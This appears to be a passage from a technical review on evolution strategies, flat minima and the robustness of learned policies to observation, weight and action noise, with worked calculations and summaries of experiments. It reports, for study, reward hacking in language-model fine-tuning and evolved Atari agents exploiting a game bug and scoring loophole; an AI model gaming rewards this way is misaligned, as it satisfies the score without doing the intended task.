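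Averages can also hide sensitive inputs. Researchers have used a measure of flatness to calculate a robustness certificate, a guaranteed limit on the damage that a small input change can do. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) gives a counterexample, at a global minimum of the loss, that violates such a guarantee by a factor of more than 210. At such a minimum, the loss gradients average to zero over the data, but the gradient at a particular input can still be large.

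There is also evidence for a link in the other direction. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) found that training image classifiers on altered images led to flatter weights when enough of those images stayed close to the originals. But this does not make the two kinds of flatness interchangeable. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) trained image generators with a learned reward and found that flattening the reward in both the input space and the weight space best protected it from exploitation.

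Some of the design choices that make an evolution strategy work also increase sensitivity to the input. On Atari, Salimans and colleagues changed the normalisation, which made the policy more sensitive to very small changes in the image early in training. On some robot tasks, they restricted the actions to a few discrete values, so the action jumped as the observation changed. This gave the search a wider variety of behaviour to choose from.

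### Noise that lasts and noise that changes

Weight noise and observation noise can affect an episode very differently even when they flip the action equally often. In the top row of the table, each flips the push 15.9% of the time. For simplicity, we can assume that the agent sees the same observation for 100 steps. The search keeps each weight perturbation fixed for the whole episode, so every push is wrong in about 16% of episodes and none is wrong in the other 84%. Observation noise is redrawn at each step, so nearly every episode contains between 9 and 23 wrong pushes.

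If a single wrong push ends the task, the agent succeeds in 84% of episodes under weight noise and in about 3 out of 100 million under observation noise. If the task allows 30 wrong pushes, the agent still succeeds in 84% of episodes under weight noise, but in more than 99.9% under observation noise. Whether weight noise or observation noise is worse therefore depends on how well the task lets the agent recover, and tolerance of one need not predict tolerance of the other.

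Treating observation noise as a form of weight noise does not fully close this gap. *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (2024) shows that every corruption of an input has an equivalent change to the weights, in which each affected weight is multiplied by some factor. This change depends on the input as well as the corruption, so an agent with a noisy sensor behaves like one whose weights change at every step. A search that holds each perturbation for a whole episode never evaluates such an agent. The variant that Stulp and Sigaud describe comes closer because it redraws its weight perturbation at every time step, but its draws still do not depend on the observation.

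### Noisy observations change the best policy

So far the question has been how well a given policy performs under noise. But a different policy may be best when observations are noisy, and flatness around the original policy does not guide the search to the better one.

Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, give a formal account. Let T(y | x) be the probability that the sensor reports state y when the true state is x, and let π(y, u) be the probability that the policy takes action u on seeing y. The agent's real behaviour in state x is then

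Σ_y T(y | x) π(y, u)

which is an average of what the policy would do in all the states that the sensor might report. If the sensor reports the wrong one of two states 20% of the time, and the policy goes left in one and right in the other, then the agent goes the wrong way 20% of the time. Weight noise instead averages the return over neighbouring policies, each of which sees the true state.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues define a policy's robustness regret as its return with accurate observations minus its return with noisy ones. A policy with zero regret is maximally robust. Policies that behave the same way in every state, like the one that always pushes right, have zero regret under any noise. So do policies that stay the same when averaged over the noisy observations. In general, a robust policy must give up some noise-free return. Their method therefore looks for policies within a chosen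 tolerance of the best noise-free return, then picks the most robust of them.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching its goal along a ledge, 8 for reaching it by a longer path with no ledge, and 0 if it falls. With accurate sensors, the ledge is better. If sensor noise makes the robot fall from the ledge 30% of the time, the ledge's average reward drops to 7 and the longer path is better. The ledge policy may still tolerate changes to its weights, because a slightly altered network with accurate sensors can walk along the ledge safely. A search that uses accurate sensors therefore does not favour the longer path.

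Memory can help even more than caution. In the two-weight example, (3, 4) points in the same direction as the observation (0.6, 0.8), so no other weights could make the linear policy flip less often than 15.9% at that observation. Doing better requires more information. If the true state stays still for nine steps, the average of nine readings has a third of the noise, and the flip probability drops to Φ(−3), or 0.13%. Tripling the weights gave the same improvement under weight noise.

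Averaging is harder when the state moves, because the agent must also predict how the state has changed since the earlier readings. The general solution is to act on a probability distribution over the possible states. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that any problem with incomplete observations can be recast as one with complete observations by treating such a distribution as the state. A network that sees only the latest reading cannot compute this distribution from its past readings, however flat its region of weight space. A network with memory could, but if observations during the search are accurate and complete, the latest reading already contains everything the agent needs, so learning to filter out noise brings no advantage.

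### What flat returns imply about actions

*Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) gives the most direct theoretical support for a link between flatness and wider robustness. It shows how flatness can protect an agent against changes to its actions. The result is about flat returns in general, not evolution strategies in particular.

They call a maximum flat with radius R if every weight change of length up to R leaves the expected return exactly the same, and some longer change lowers it. They call a policy action-robust with radius Δ if the return also stays the same when any shift of length up to Δ is added to the action at each step. Their proposition is that a flat maximum gives an action-robust policy with

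Δ ≤ ‖D_θ‖ R + terms of order R²

The proof assumes that the policy draws its action from a Gaussian with a fixed covariance and a mean that depends on the weights. A small weight change ε moves the mean action in state s by δ(s) ≈ D_θ ε, which has the same effect as adding δ(s) to every action drawn. So the altered policy has the same return as the original policy with shifted actions, and flatness implies that this return has not dropped.

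This argument is sound for action shifts that some small weight change could produce, but not for every shift of length up to ‖D_θ‖R. If a weight change of length 1 can move one joint by 10 but another by only 0.1, then ‖D_θ‖ is 10, but flatness gives no information about a shift of 5 in the second joint. The formula also gives an upper bound on the radius, while a guarantee needs a lower bound. Finally, a single weight change produces a fixed shift for each state, so the proof does not cover ordinary action noise, which varies from step to step even in the same state.

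Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adapt the proposition to language model training and address some of its gaps. They assume that D_θ has full row rank, which means that for every direction in action space, some weight change moves the action that way. They also let the return drop slightly within the flat region, which is more realistic than requiring it to stay constant. Their episodes have only one step, so they avoid the problem of shifts that vary over time.

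Lee and Yoon's experiments go beyond their theorem by adding sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to PPO. At each update, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. It therefore trains against an approximately worst-case weight change, whereas an evolution strategy averages over random ones. Lee and Yoon trained PPO with and without SAM on three simulated robots, five times each, and then disturbed the robots. The robustness ratios below are calculated from the returns they report.

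| Disturbance | HalfCheetah, PPO → with SAM | Hopper, PPO → with SAM | Walker2d, PPO → with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.31 → 0.76 | 0.46 → 0.61 | 0.12 → 0.40 |
| Torso 20% heavier | 0.80 → 0.95 | 0.48 → 1.00 | 0.16 → 1.02 |
| Friction 12% lower | 1.01 → 1.00 | 0.51 → 0.78 | 0.95 → 1.01 |

SAM also reduced the damage from noise in the rewards during training. On HalfCheetah, such noise lowered PPO's return by 1,132 points without SAM and by 540 with it. Lee and Yoon give an informal argument rather than a proof for changes in the body or the reward, so the support there is experimental.

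These gains are large, but flatness may not be the only cause. On HalfCheetah, SAM cut the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, from about 15,200 to 276. On Hopper, the eigenvalue fell only from 131 to 81, yet the ratio for the heavier torso rose from 0.48 to 1.00. SAM also improved the policies' returns without any disturbance, from 4,800 to about 6,500 on HalfCheetah, so these tests, unlike the Humanoid test, do not compare policies of equal quality. The difference was much smaller on cart-pole, where both versions of PPO scored a perfect 500 without noise. Noise in the action choice reduced the return to 464 without SAM and to 481 with it.

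Lee and Yoon repeated the robot tests with TRPO, but the returns they print for plain TRPO under changed mass and friction are identical to those for plain PPO. Only the action-noise results can therefore count as separate evidence, and they show a similar gain. SAM also needs a carefully chosen step. In their tests on Hopper, a step of 0.01 worked best, 0.005 brought little gain, and 0.05 made training unstable.

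The benefit has not carried over to all agents. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights to shop on a simulated website. Noise in its internal signals cut its success rate from 57% to 19%. An agent trained with a version of SAM dropped from 52% to 15%, keeping a slightly smaller share of its performance. With a method that put less noise on the most sensitive parts of the network, the success rate fell only from 60% to 30%. These tests, too, mainly disturbed the policy rather than its observations.

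None of Lee and Yoon's experiments adds noise to the observations. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, cites their work for robustness to "action, state, and reward uncertainties". That is accurate only if "state" refers to how the robot's state changes, which the tests with altered mass and friction covered, and not to what the robot observes.

One can nevertheless work out what their kind of robustness would imply for observations. A small observation error e moves the mean action by about D_s e. If the policy really does tolerate every action shift of length up to Δ at each step, then it also tolerates every observation error with

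‖e‖ ≤ Δ / ‖D_s‖

to first order. A policy that can absorb action shifts of 0.2 can therefore absorb observation errors of 0.02 if ‖D_s‖ is 10, but only 0.002 if ‖D_s‖ is 100. Flatness can contribute to Δ, but it doesn't set ‖D_s‖. For that, the training has to include noisy observations or limit the policy's sensitivity to its input directly.

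## How evolved policies fail outside their training conditions

An early test of evolved policies on noisy observations used Atari games. In *An Atari Model Zoo*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) collected and publicly released agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 games. OpenAI's evolution strategy and the genetic algorithm from *Deep Neuroevolution* were evolutionary. A2C and IMPALA were policy gradient methods. DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X were value-based, meaning the network estimates how much reward each action will bring and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

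All seven used much the same network. It took the last four frames of the game as input, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It passed them through three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and then a fully connected layer.

### Observation noise on 13 games

Such and colleagues ran the noise tests on 13 of the games, using three runs of each algorithm. They added increasingly strong Gaussian noise to the images that the trained agents saw, and plotted the scores in two ways, both of which set the score for random play to zero.

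The methods that learn a policy directly, including the evolution strategy and the genetic algorithm, lost a smaller share of their noise-free scores than the value-based methods did. This advantage was much less clear when scores were compared with the best score any algorithm reached on each game, because the value-based methods scored higher overall. The first comparison excludes three games because at least one algorithm did worse than random play on them even without noise.

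A poor policy may lose little under noise because its score is already low. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, A2C and both evolutionary methods converged on the same poor behaviour. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, describe what is probably the same routine in their own evolved agents, in which the submarine dives to the bottom, shoots left and right, and soon runs out of oxygen. This behaviour hardly depends on what the screen shows, so noise on the screen barely lowers the score. It resembles the cart-pole policy that always pushes right. Such and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed repeating the test with agents that had all reached human-level scores.

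In the gradient-trained networks, the first layer put the most weight on the newest frame, while the evolved networks weighted all four frames about equally. This difference could matter for noise, because an equal average of four frames carries half the noise of a single frame if the noise is independent from frame to frame. But random, untrained filters also weight the frames about equally, so the pattern may only mean that evolution had done little to shape the first layer.

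### Weight noise, and the clash with the Humanoid result

Such and colleagues also added noise to the weights. A2C and IMPALA kept a larger share of their scores than the two evolutionary methods did, although the pattern varied from game to game. The researchers had thought the evolutionary methods might do best, since both train by perturbing weights.

This seems to contradict the Humanoid experiment, in which the evolution strategy's policies tolerated weight noise better than those of a policy gradient method. Joel Lehman worked on both papers, so the difference in results is unlikely to come from rival groups of researchers favouring their own methods. The tests differed in several ways.

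The Humanoid test added noise to every weight in the network, but the Atari test added it only to the convolutional layers, because the later layers differ in structure between algorithms. In the standard network of this design, the convolutional layers hold fewer than 5% of the weights. The average return that an evolution strategy maximizes falls with the curvature summed over all the weights, so the search can lower that sum by reducing curvature in the fully connected layer while leaving the convolutional filters fragile. A test on the filters alone would then miss most of the tolerance to noise that the search produced.

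The Humanoid test also compared policies with equal returns, whereas the Atari test did not match the agents' returns. Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that the normalisation Salimans and colleagues used on Atari makes the output more sensitive to changes in the weights. If the evolution strategy's agents in the zoo kept this normalisation, it would have hurt them in a test of weight noise. A2C and IMPALA may also find flatter solutions than TRPO, the policy gradient method in the Humanoid test.

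Neither paper distinguishes between these explanations. Still, the Atari result is evidence against a general rule that, across all tasks and layers, training by perturbing the weights makes a policy more tolerant of weight perturbations than training by following the gradient.

### Random starts in eight games

Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested a simpler change than sensor noise by varying when play began. Each episode opened with up to 30 "no-ops", steps in which the agent does nothing while the game runs. They call this environment noise. The network always took the action with the highest output, so a policy should have played the same game whenever it had the same start.

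The researchers trained networks of about 1.7 million weights on eight games, using OpenAI's evolution strategy and a simpler "canonical" one from the 1970s. In each round, the canonical strategy makes 798 altered copies of the current network, scores each copy in a single episode, and replaces the current network with a weighted mean of the best 50. The researchers ran each method three times per game and tested each final policy for 30 episodes. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the test scores for the best run.

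| Game | OpenAI's evolution strategy | Canonical evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 4,940 ± 0 | 5,879 ± 1,725 |
| BeamRider | 4,617 ± 1,173 | 1,591 ± 576 |
| Breakout | 26 ± 6 | 106 ± 158 |
| Enduro | 115 ± 17 | 87 ± 19 |
| Pong | 21 ± 0 | 21 ± 0 |
| Qbert | 12,775 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| Seaquest | 1,424 ± 27 | 2,850 ± 599 |
| SpaceInvaders | 2,327 ± 548 | 2,186 ± 1,279 |

In Breakout, the best policy digs a hole through one side of the wall and sends the ball behind it, which earns many points quickly. From other starting conditions, the same policy loses almost at once.

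The Qbert average is even less typical of any single game, because the policy relied on a bug that it triggered in only 8 of the 30 episodes. The other 22 ended with low scores. In the successful episodes, the policy finished the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random, until the platforms blinked and the game awarded it up to nearly a million points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why the game does this. Another Qbert policy exploited the rules without a bug. It repeatedly jumped off the platforms so that an enemy followed it and died, which earned enough points to win back the lost life.

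We cannot calculate a robustness ratio from these figures because Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not report scores from a single fixed start. Lehman and colleagues had left open whether tolerance of changed weights extends to noise in the environment, and these figures show that on some games it did not extend even to a few idle steps at the start.

The training episodes also included random no-ops, but the search still produced policies that failed under this kind of variation. A likely cause is that the search scored each candidate on a single episode.

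### How selection favours unreliable policies

Suppose a generation holds 1,000 policies. Half are reliable, with an average return of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The other half are less reliable, with an average return of 95 and a standard deviation of 40. The search scores each policy once.

A score above 150 is five standard deviations above a reliable policy's mean, so about 0.0001 of the 500 reliable policies are expected to exceed it. For an unreliable policy, it is only (150 − 95)/40 = 1.375 standard deviations above the mean, so 8.5% of them, or about 42 of 500, exceed it. If the search keeps the best 50 policies, practically all of them come from the worse, unreliable group. The scores used to select them average about 165, but their true average is still 95.

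The damage depends on how strongly the search selects. If it kept the best 500 instead of the best 50, about 270 of them would be reliable. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) finds a similar effect in a mathematical model of evolution, in which stronger selection rewards luck more than heritable fitness past a sharp transition.

Whether the search favours unreliable policies also depends on how it uses the scores. An unreliable policy in this example beats a reliable one only 45% of the time, so a method that uses the ranks of all the policies, as OpenAI's evolution strategy does, would favour the reliable half. The canonical evolution strategy and most genetic algorithms favour unreliable policies here because they use only the top scorers.

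The Atari scores fit this account. With the three runs of each method paired in order of mean score, the canonical version has the larger standard deviation in 18 of the 24 pairs, and OpenAI's version in 5. This is weak evidence, because the two versions also differ in weight decay and in how they draw their perturbations, and because higher scores often come with larger spreads.

In a genetic algorithm, a lucky score can do harm for many generations. The best single score in the example would be around 217. If the algorithm stores that score and keeps the policy until another policy scores higher, no reliable policy will ever replace it.

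*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) found that the obvious fix, scoring parents again in each generation, can backfire. On simple discrete problems, algorithms that kept the old scores tolerated far more noise. Each new evaluation risks giving a good parent a falsely low score and replacing it with a worse child, and worse children are easy to produce near the optimum. Keeping a falsely high score did little harm, because the search could find a nearby solution whose true score was that high. The search could not do this in the example above, where no policy has a true average anywhere near 217.

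### What repeated episodes repair

The usual remedy is to score each policy on several episodes and take the average. When luck affects all candidates equally, one can calculate how much this helps. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a paper about language models that improve themselves by testing proposed changes, gives the amount by which the best measured candidate's score exceeds its true value:

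overstatement = (1 − h²) · s · κ

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of a set of standard Gaussian draws, one per candidate. For 100 candidates, κ is about 2.5.

If true returns have a standard deviation of 10 and luck has a standard deviation of 20, then s = √(10² + 20²) = 22.4 and h² = 100/500 = 0.2. The winner appears to be 56 points better than average but is only 11 points better. With 16 episodes per candidate, the standard deviation of luck falls to 5 and h² rises to 0.8. The winner then appears to be 28 points better than average and is 22 points better. Averaging during the search therefore improves both the choice of winner and the estimate of its score.

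Unequal luck is much harder to remove by averaging. The next table shows which of the 1,000 policies end up in the best 50.

| Episodes per policy | Unreliable policies among the best 50 | True average return of the best 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 95.0 |
| 25 | 48 | 95.2 |
| 100 | 24 | 97.6 |
| 400 | 1 | 99.9 |

Averaging over n episodes divides both standard deviations by √n, so the unreliable group stays four times as spread out as the reliable one. At 25 episodes, the unreliable group's averages still have a standard deviation of 8, and its luckiest policies still score well above the reliable group. Getting rid of nearly all the unreliable policies takes 400,000 episodes per generation.

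Re-testing only the leaders takes less computation, but it can't recover a reliable policy that scored too low to be among them. The genetic algorithm from *Deep Neuroevolution* re-tests ten leaders, and in this example all ten would be unreliable, because the best of the 500 reliable policies would score about 130 in its single episode, behind about 95 unreliable ones.

Re-testing can change which candidate wins a search. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used CMA-ES, a relative of the cross-entropy method, to search for reward functions rather than policies. The best candidate scored 0.707 during the search, on three random seeds per task. When the researchers re-tested the three finalists on ten fresh seeds per task, all three scored lower, and a different one came first with 0.596. Lucky first scores could explain the drop, but they don't explain why the three finalists from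 a plain random search scored higher on re-testing. The two methods used different fresh seeds, which may account for part of the contrast.

### Measuring the spread of a policy's returns

An average over many episodes can still hide how often a policy fails. Flageat and colleagues use the term reproducibility for how similar a policy's returns are when it repeats the task, and measure it with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the returns from their own median. For returns of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 190, the median is 100, the distances are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 90, and the MAD is 5. The standard deviation is 37, almost all of it due to the 190. Flageat and colleagues also report the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the returns.

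To compare policies, they subtract the spread from the average:

lower confidence bound = average return − α · spread

The user chooses α. At 0, only the average counts, and a larger α favours steadier policies.

Because the MAD ignores outliers, it can miss the failures that matter most. Flageat and colleagues give the example of a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%. Suppose a superb breakfast scores 100 and a burnt one 0. The robot's median is 100, and most of its scores equal the median, so its MAD is 0, as is its interquartile range. Both measures would also be 0 for a robot that scored 85 every morning. The standard deviation is about 36 for the first robot and 0 for the second. For failures that happen less than a quarter of the time, it is safer to use the standard deviation or count the failures.

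Flageat and colleagues trained OpenAI's evolution strategy and two gradient-based methods, SAC and TD3, on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and HalfCheetah. They also built a variant, R-ES, which runs each candidate for 32 episodes and rewards a high average and a low standard deviation equally. They ran every combination ten times and tested each final policy over 256 episodes. The results with noisy observations were as follows.

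| | SAC | TD3 | Evolution strategy | R-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, average return | −184 | 158 | 4,594 | 4,644 |
| Ant, MAD | 56 | 144 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| HalfCheetah, average return | 2,505 | 2,858 | 2,782 | 2,947 |
| HalfCheetah, MAD | 280 | 230 | 193 | 127 |

These policies had trained with the same noise, so the numbers measure how well each method learns from noisy observations but not how its policies handle new noise. The MAD also understates how much the evolution strategy's results vary on Ant. The lower confidence bounds in the paper imply a standard deviation of about 105, compared with 158 for SAC and 238 for TD3. The evolution strategy still varied the least, and it was the only one of the three that learned the task.

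The evolution strategy did not always have the lower spread. On HalfCheetah, TD3 had a lower MAD with noise in the actions, starting states, weights or rewards. A low spread can also occur with a poor return. With weight noise on Ant, R-ES had a MAD of 0 and an average return of 6.

The comparison of R-ES with the ordinary evolution strategy is the most useful result on lucky policies. R-ES had a smaller MAD in all ten combinations of robot and noise, and a higher average return in eight. The experiment does not separate the effect of averaging 32 episodes from that of penalizing spread.

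### Conditions that never vary in training

Repeated episodes give information only about conditions that differ between episodes. If every sensor is accurate throughout the search, a thousand episodes contain no more evidence about noisy sensors than one does. In the earlier two-weight policy, the input to the stray weight of 40 was always 0 in training, so the weight didn't affect any return, and no amount of averaging or re-testing would have exposed it.

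In a deterministic game with a fixed start, a policy that always takes its top action gets the same score in every episode, so running more episodes adds no information. Its scores have zero spread, but it could have learned a fixed sequence of moves that a single idle step would ruin.

Robustness to conditions that rarely occur in training is almost as hard to select for as robustness to conditions that never occur. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes has a 74% chance of completing 30 episodes without failing. For rare conditions to affect selection, the search has to include them deliberately and often, for example by varying the robot's body or starting position.

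### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies evolve policies on clean observations and then test them with fresh noise at every step. Nisioti and colleagues, for instance, used fixed offsets.

Gradient-trained policies fail in this way too, so the fragility is not unique to evolution. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses results for PPO on HalfCheetah, where policies trained without noise performed much worse when observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 or 0.15 was added. Action noise of the same size did less damage. We cannot tell from these results whether evolved policies are more or less fragile than gradient-trained ones.

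A round of evolution after ordinary training did not raise robustness scores in *Finetuning Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Evolutionary Strategies* (2025), which tested SAC controllers for two simulated robots, each with two links and too few motors to control both directly. On the first robot, performance rose from 0.504 to 0.524, while the robustness score fell from 0.700 to 0.692. On the second, the robustness score fell from 0.800 to 0.796. The drops are too small to show that evolution did harm, but some gain might be expected if perturbing the weights gave general robustness.

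*Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) is the closest recent test of evolved policies under sensor noise added after training. It used the cross-entropy method and CMA-ES to evolve controllers for four simulated robots that explore a corridor using cameras. The researchers then added Gaussian noise to the images, at 5%, 10% and 15% of the signal range. Judging by maps of where the robots went, the controller from the cross-entropy method lost little performance even at 15%.

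The controllers' robustness probably came partly from a separate network, trained beforehand, that compressed each image to 32 numbers. The evolved network, which had 3,704 weights, received these numbers instead of the images. This compression tends to discard fine detail, including much of the noise. The lighting also varied during training, so the controllers had already been exposed to some changes in the camera images.

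Changing the collision rule hurt these controllers far more. During training, any collision ended the episode. In the main tests, robots could recover from collisions, and the controller from the cross-entropy method visited an average of 20.4 of the corridor's 22 sectors. When a collision stopped a robot for good and left it in the others' way, that average fell to 11.5 sectors and the reward dropped from 4,673 to 752. The CMA-ES controller turned away from obstacles more often, and its average fell less, from 19.4 sectors to 13.6.

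Such differences were barely visible in the training scores. The researchers scored each candidate on a single episode, because running more would have taken too much computing time, and every training episode began with the robots in the same formation. Two CMA-ES settings that differed only in weight decay reached similar peaks in training, with average rewards of 726 and 675. In the main tests, which used six formations and longer episodes, their final controllers averaged 4,588 and 890.

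## Adding noise to the search itself

Making the search noisier is one possible response to fragile evolved policies. It doesn't change what the agent observes, but it can affect where the search ends up, and the effect depends on the kind of noise. A larger mutation size σ sends the altered copies further from the centre. Random error in the update moves the centre itself, and some methods add more of this movement on purpose. Noise in the scores makes good copies harder to tell from bad ones.

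### Larger mutations

A larger σ pushes the search harder toward flat regions and away from solutions that need precise weights. In the earlier example of a sharp peak and a broad one, an evolution strategy switched to the broad peak at about σ = 0.0077.

A genetic algorithm without elitism can switch at a smaller σ. In the model from *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, offspring inherit their parents' mutations and add their own, so the population spreads more widely than it would from a single mutation. In the model's solution for the same two peaks, the switch occurs at about σ = 0.0057.

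The population also has to survive its mutations. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes networks that copy their own weights. The researchers evolved 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, from 3 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per weight, for up to 5,000 generations. Viability fell faster at higher rates, and most populations died out at the highest rate. Among organisms that stayed viable, average accuracy rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. This is a harsher test than ordinary policy search, where mutations cannot damage the copying process.

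Selection in that system favoured lower mutation rates, down to zero. The same could happen in any search that lets individuals carry their own mutation size. As Lehman and colleagues point out, a policy can become trivially robust to mutation if its own settings allow only tiny mutations. OpenAI's evolution strategy avoids this because its mutation size, σ, is fixed.

### Random movement in the update

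An evolution strategy also moves at random, because it estimates the uphill direction from a limited number of copies. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, work out how far it moves when the search standardises its scores. This means subtracting the mean score from each copy's score and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives Zᵢ. With N copies and a step size α, the update is

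θ_new = θ + (α / N) · Σᵢ Zᵢ εᵢ

Suppose the landscape is linear, with gradient g. Split each perturbation εᵢ into uᵢ, its component along the gradient, and εᵢ⊥, the rest. The component uᵢ is a standard Gaussian draw, and εᵢ⊥ has d − 1 independent directions, where d is the number of weights. Only uᵢ affects the score, so copy i scores

F(θ) + σ‖g‖uᵢ

These scores have mean F(θ) and standard deviation σ‖g‖ across copies. If the sample's mean and standard deviation match these values, standardising the scores gives Zᵢ = uᵢ.

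The movement along the gradient is then (α/N) Σ uᵢ². Each uᵢ² averages 1, so the expected movement is α.

The movement at right angles is (α/N) Σ uᵢ εᵢ⊥. Each term in the sum has an average squared length of d − 1. The terms are independent and average zero, so their squared lengths add up to N(d − 1). Multiplying by α²/N² and taking the square root gives a typical sideways step of

α · √((d − 1) / N)

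For a model with 7 billion weights, 30 copies and α = 0.0005, the step along the gradient is 0.0005. The sideways step is 0.0005 × √(7,000,000,000 / 30), or about 7.6, which is about 15,000 times as long.

The sideways step does less harm than it might seem to, because it is spread over 7 billion weights. Each weight moves by about α/√N = 0.00009, while the copies in that experiment used σ = 0.001. If the landscape curves downwards and Q is the matrix of downward curvatures, the average copy loses (σ²/2) · Tr Q, but the sideways step lowers the centre by only (α²/2N) · Tr Q, 120 times less.

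The centre's score can therefore rise even when every copy scores worse. Dailey and colleagues saw this in language models and in a network of 60,000 weights trained from scratch to recognise handwritten digits. For most of that network's training, the centre kept improving even though nearly all the copies were worse.

Random movement pushes the search somewhat towards flatter regions, because it lowers the centre's fitness more on a sharp peak than on a broad one. But with these settings, this effect is far weaker than that of σ.

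Without weight decay, random movement also determines how fast an idle weight drifts, such as the earlier one whose input was always 0 in training. Standardising the scores keeps the step almost the same length however little information they carry, because the squares of the Zᵢ always add up to N. After t updates, the drift has a standard deviation of α√(t/N).

The drift adds up over many idle weights. Suppose a linear policy has a useful weight of 3 on an input of 1, plus 1,000 weights on pixels that stay black. With N = 16 and α = 0.02, 10,000 updates move each idle weight by about 0.5. If the idle weights started at zero, they now form a vector of length about 16. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every input would almost never flip the original policy's decision, but after the random walk it flips the decision about 3% of the time. More noise in the update would raise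 that rate.

### Langevin noise

Langevin dynamics, a method from physics, adds random movement on purpose. At each step it follows the gradient and adds a fresh vector ξ of standard Gaussian draws:

θ_new = θ + λ∇J(θ) + √(2λT) · ξ

Here λ is the step size and T, the temperature, sets the amount of noise. If the steps are small and the search runs long enough, the distribution over weights settles to a stationary density proportional to exp(J/T).

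The density at any one point depends only on J at that point, so the top of the highest peak is always the single most likely place. Broad peaks benefit because they contain more good points. Near the top of a peak with height h and downward curvature q, the density is roughly Gaussian with variance T/q. The total probability of the peak is therefore proportional to

exp(h/T) · √(T/q)

The sharp peak has height 10 and curvature 100,000, and the broad peak has height 8 and curvature 3,200. The relative time the search spends on the broad peak is multiplied by √(100,000/3,200) = 5.6 because of its width, and divided by exp(2/T) because of its lower height. The search therefore spends about ten times as long on the sharp peak at T = 0.5, equal time on both at about T = 1.2, and twice as long on the broad peak at T = 2.

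The factors for width multiply across weights, so if the broad peak had the same advantage in each of 100 weights, the switch would come at about T = 0.012. *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* (2018) uses this kind of argument to explain why noisy gradient training should find flat solutions in large networks. *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018) argues that in high dimensions a wide minimum can be favored despite a higher training error.

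Bruno, Hwang and colleagues (2025) are less convinced. In *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, they call the distribution that ordinary Langevin methods target "largely indifferent to landscape geometry". *Entropy-SGD* (2016) also objects that such methods can trade height for breadth only by changing the temperature. Both objections fit the formula above, in which lowering T makes the search settle close to a peak but also removes the preference for broad peaks.

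The formula describes the long run, and a search that stops earlier may still be on the first peak it found. In the *Entropy-SGD* experiments on two image classifiers, plain Langevin training converged slowly and generalised much worse than a method that targets wide regions directly.

Bruno and colleagues get a stronger preference for flatness by combining two kinds of noise. They compute the gradient at randomly perturbed weights, θ + σε, and then add Langevin noise to the step. They set the perturbation size to σ = T^0.275, where T is the temperature, so both shrink together. Perturbing the weights adds the same curvature penalty as the altered copies in an evolution strategy, so adding Langevin noise to an evolution strategy should have a similar effect. However, their experiments are on image classification and related tasks, not on agents.

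### Noise in the scores

Score noise affects the search differently. Suppose each score contains a random error with standard deviation s, unrelated to the policy. Dailey and colleagues follow the optimisation papers in calling this "observation noise". On the linear landscape, copy i now scores

F(θ) + σ‖g‖uᵢ + sξᵢ

where ξᵢ is a standard Gaussian draw. The standard deviation of the scores rises to √(σ²‖g‖² + s²), and standardising divides by it. The expected movement along the gradient shrinks from α to αc, where

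c = σ‖g‖ / √(σ²‖g‖² + s²)

The sideways step stays the same length. For example, if ‖g‖ = 10, σ = 0.02 and s = 2, then c is 0.10, so the search makes a tenth of the progress it would make with exact scores. Averaging 100 episodes per copy would cut s to 0.2 and raise c to 0.71. Making σ ten times larger would also raise c to 0.71 without extra episodes, if the landscape were linear.

On a curved landscape, a large σ adds its own error, because the copies' scores increasingly reflect curvature instead of slope. The formula becomes

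c = σ‖g‖ / √(σ²‖g‖² + (σ⁴/2) · Tr Q² + s²)

and it is highest at

σ* = (2s² / Tr Q²)^¼

The next table gives an example with 10,000 weights, each with a downward curvature of 1, and the same ‖g‖ = 10 and s = 2.

| Mutation size σ | Signal left, c | Average loss of the copies from curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.168 (σ*) | 0.51 | 141 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 5,000 |

At σ*, the copies' scores have a standard deviation of only about 3, so nearly every copy scores far worse than the centre, but their ranking is most informative.

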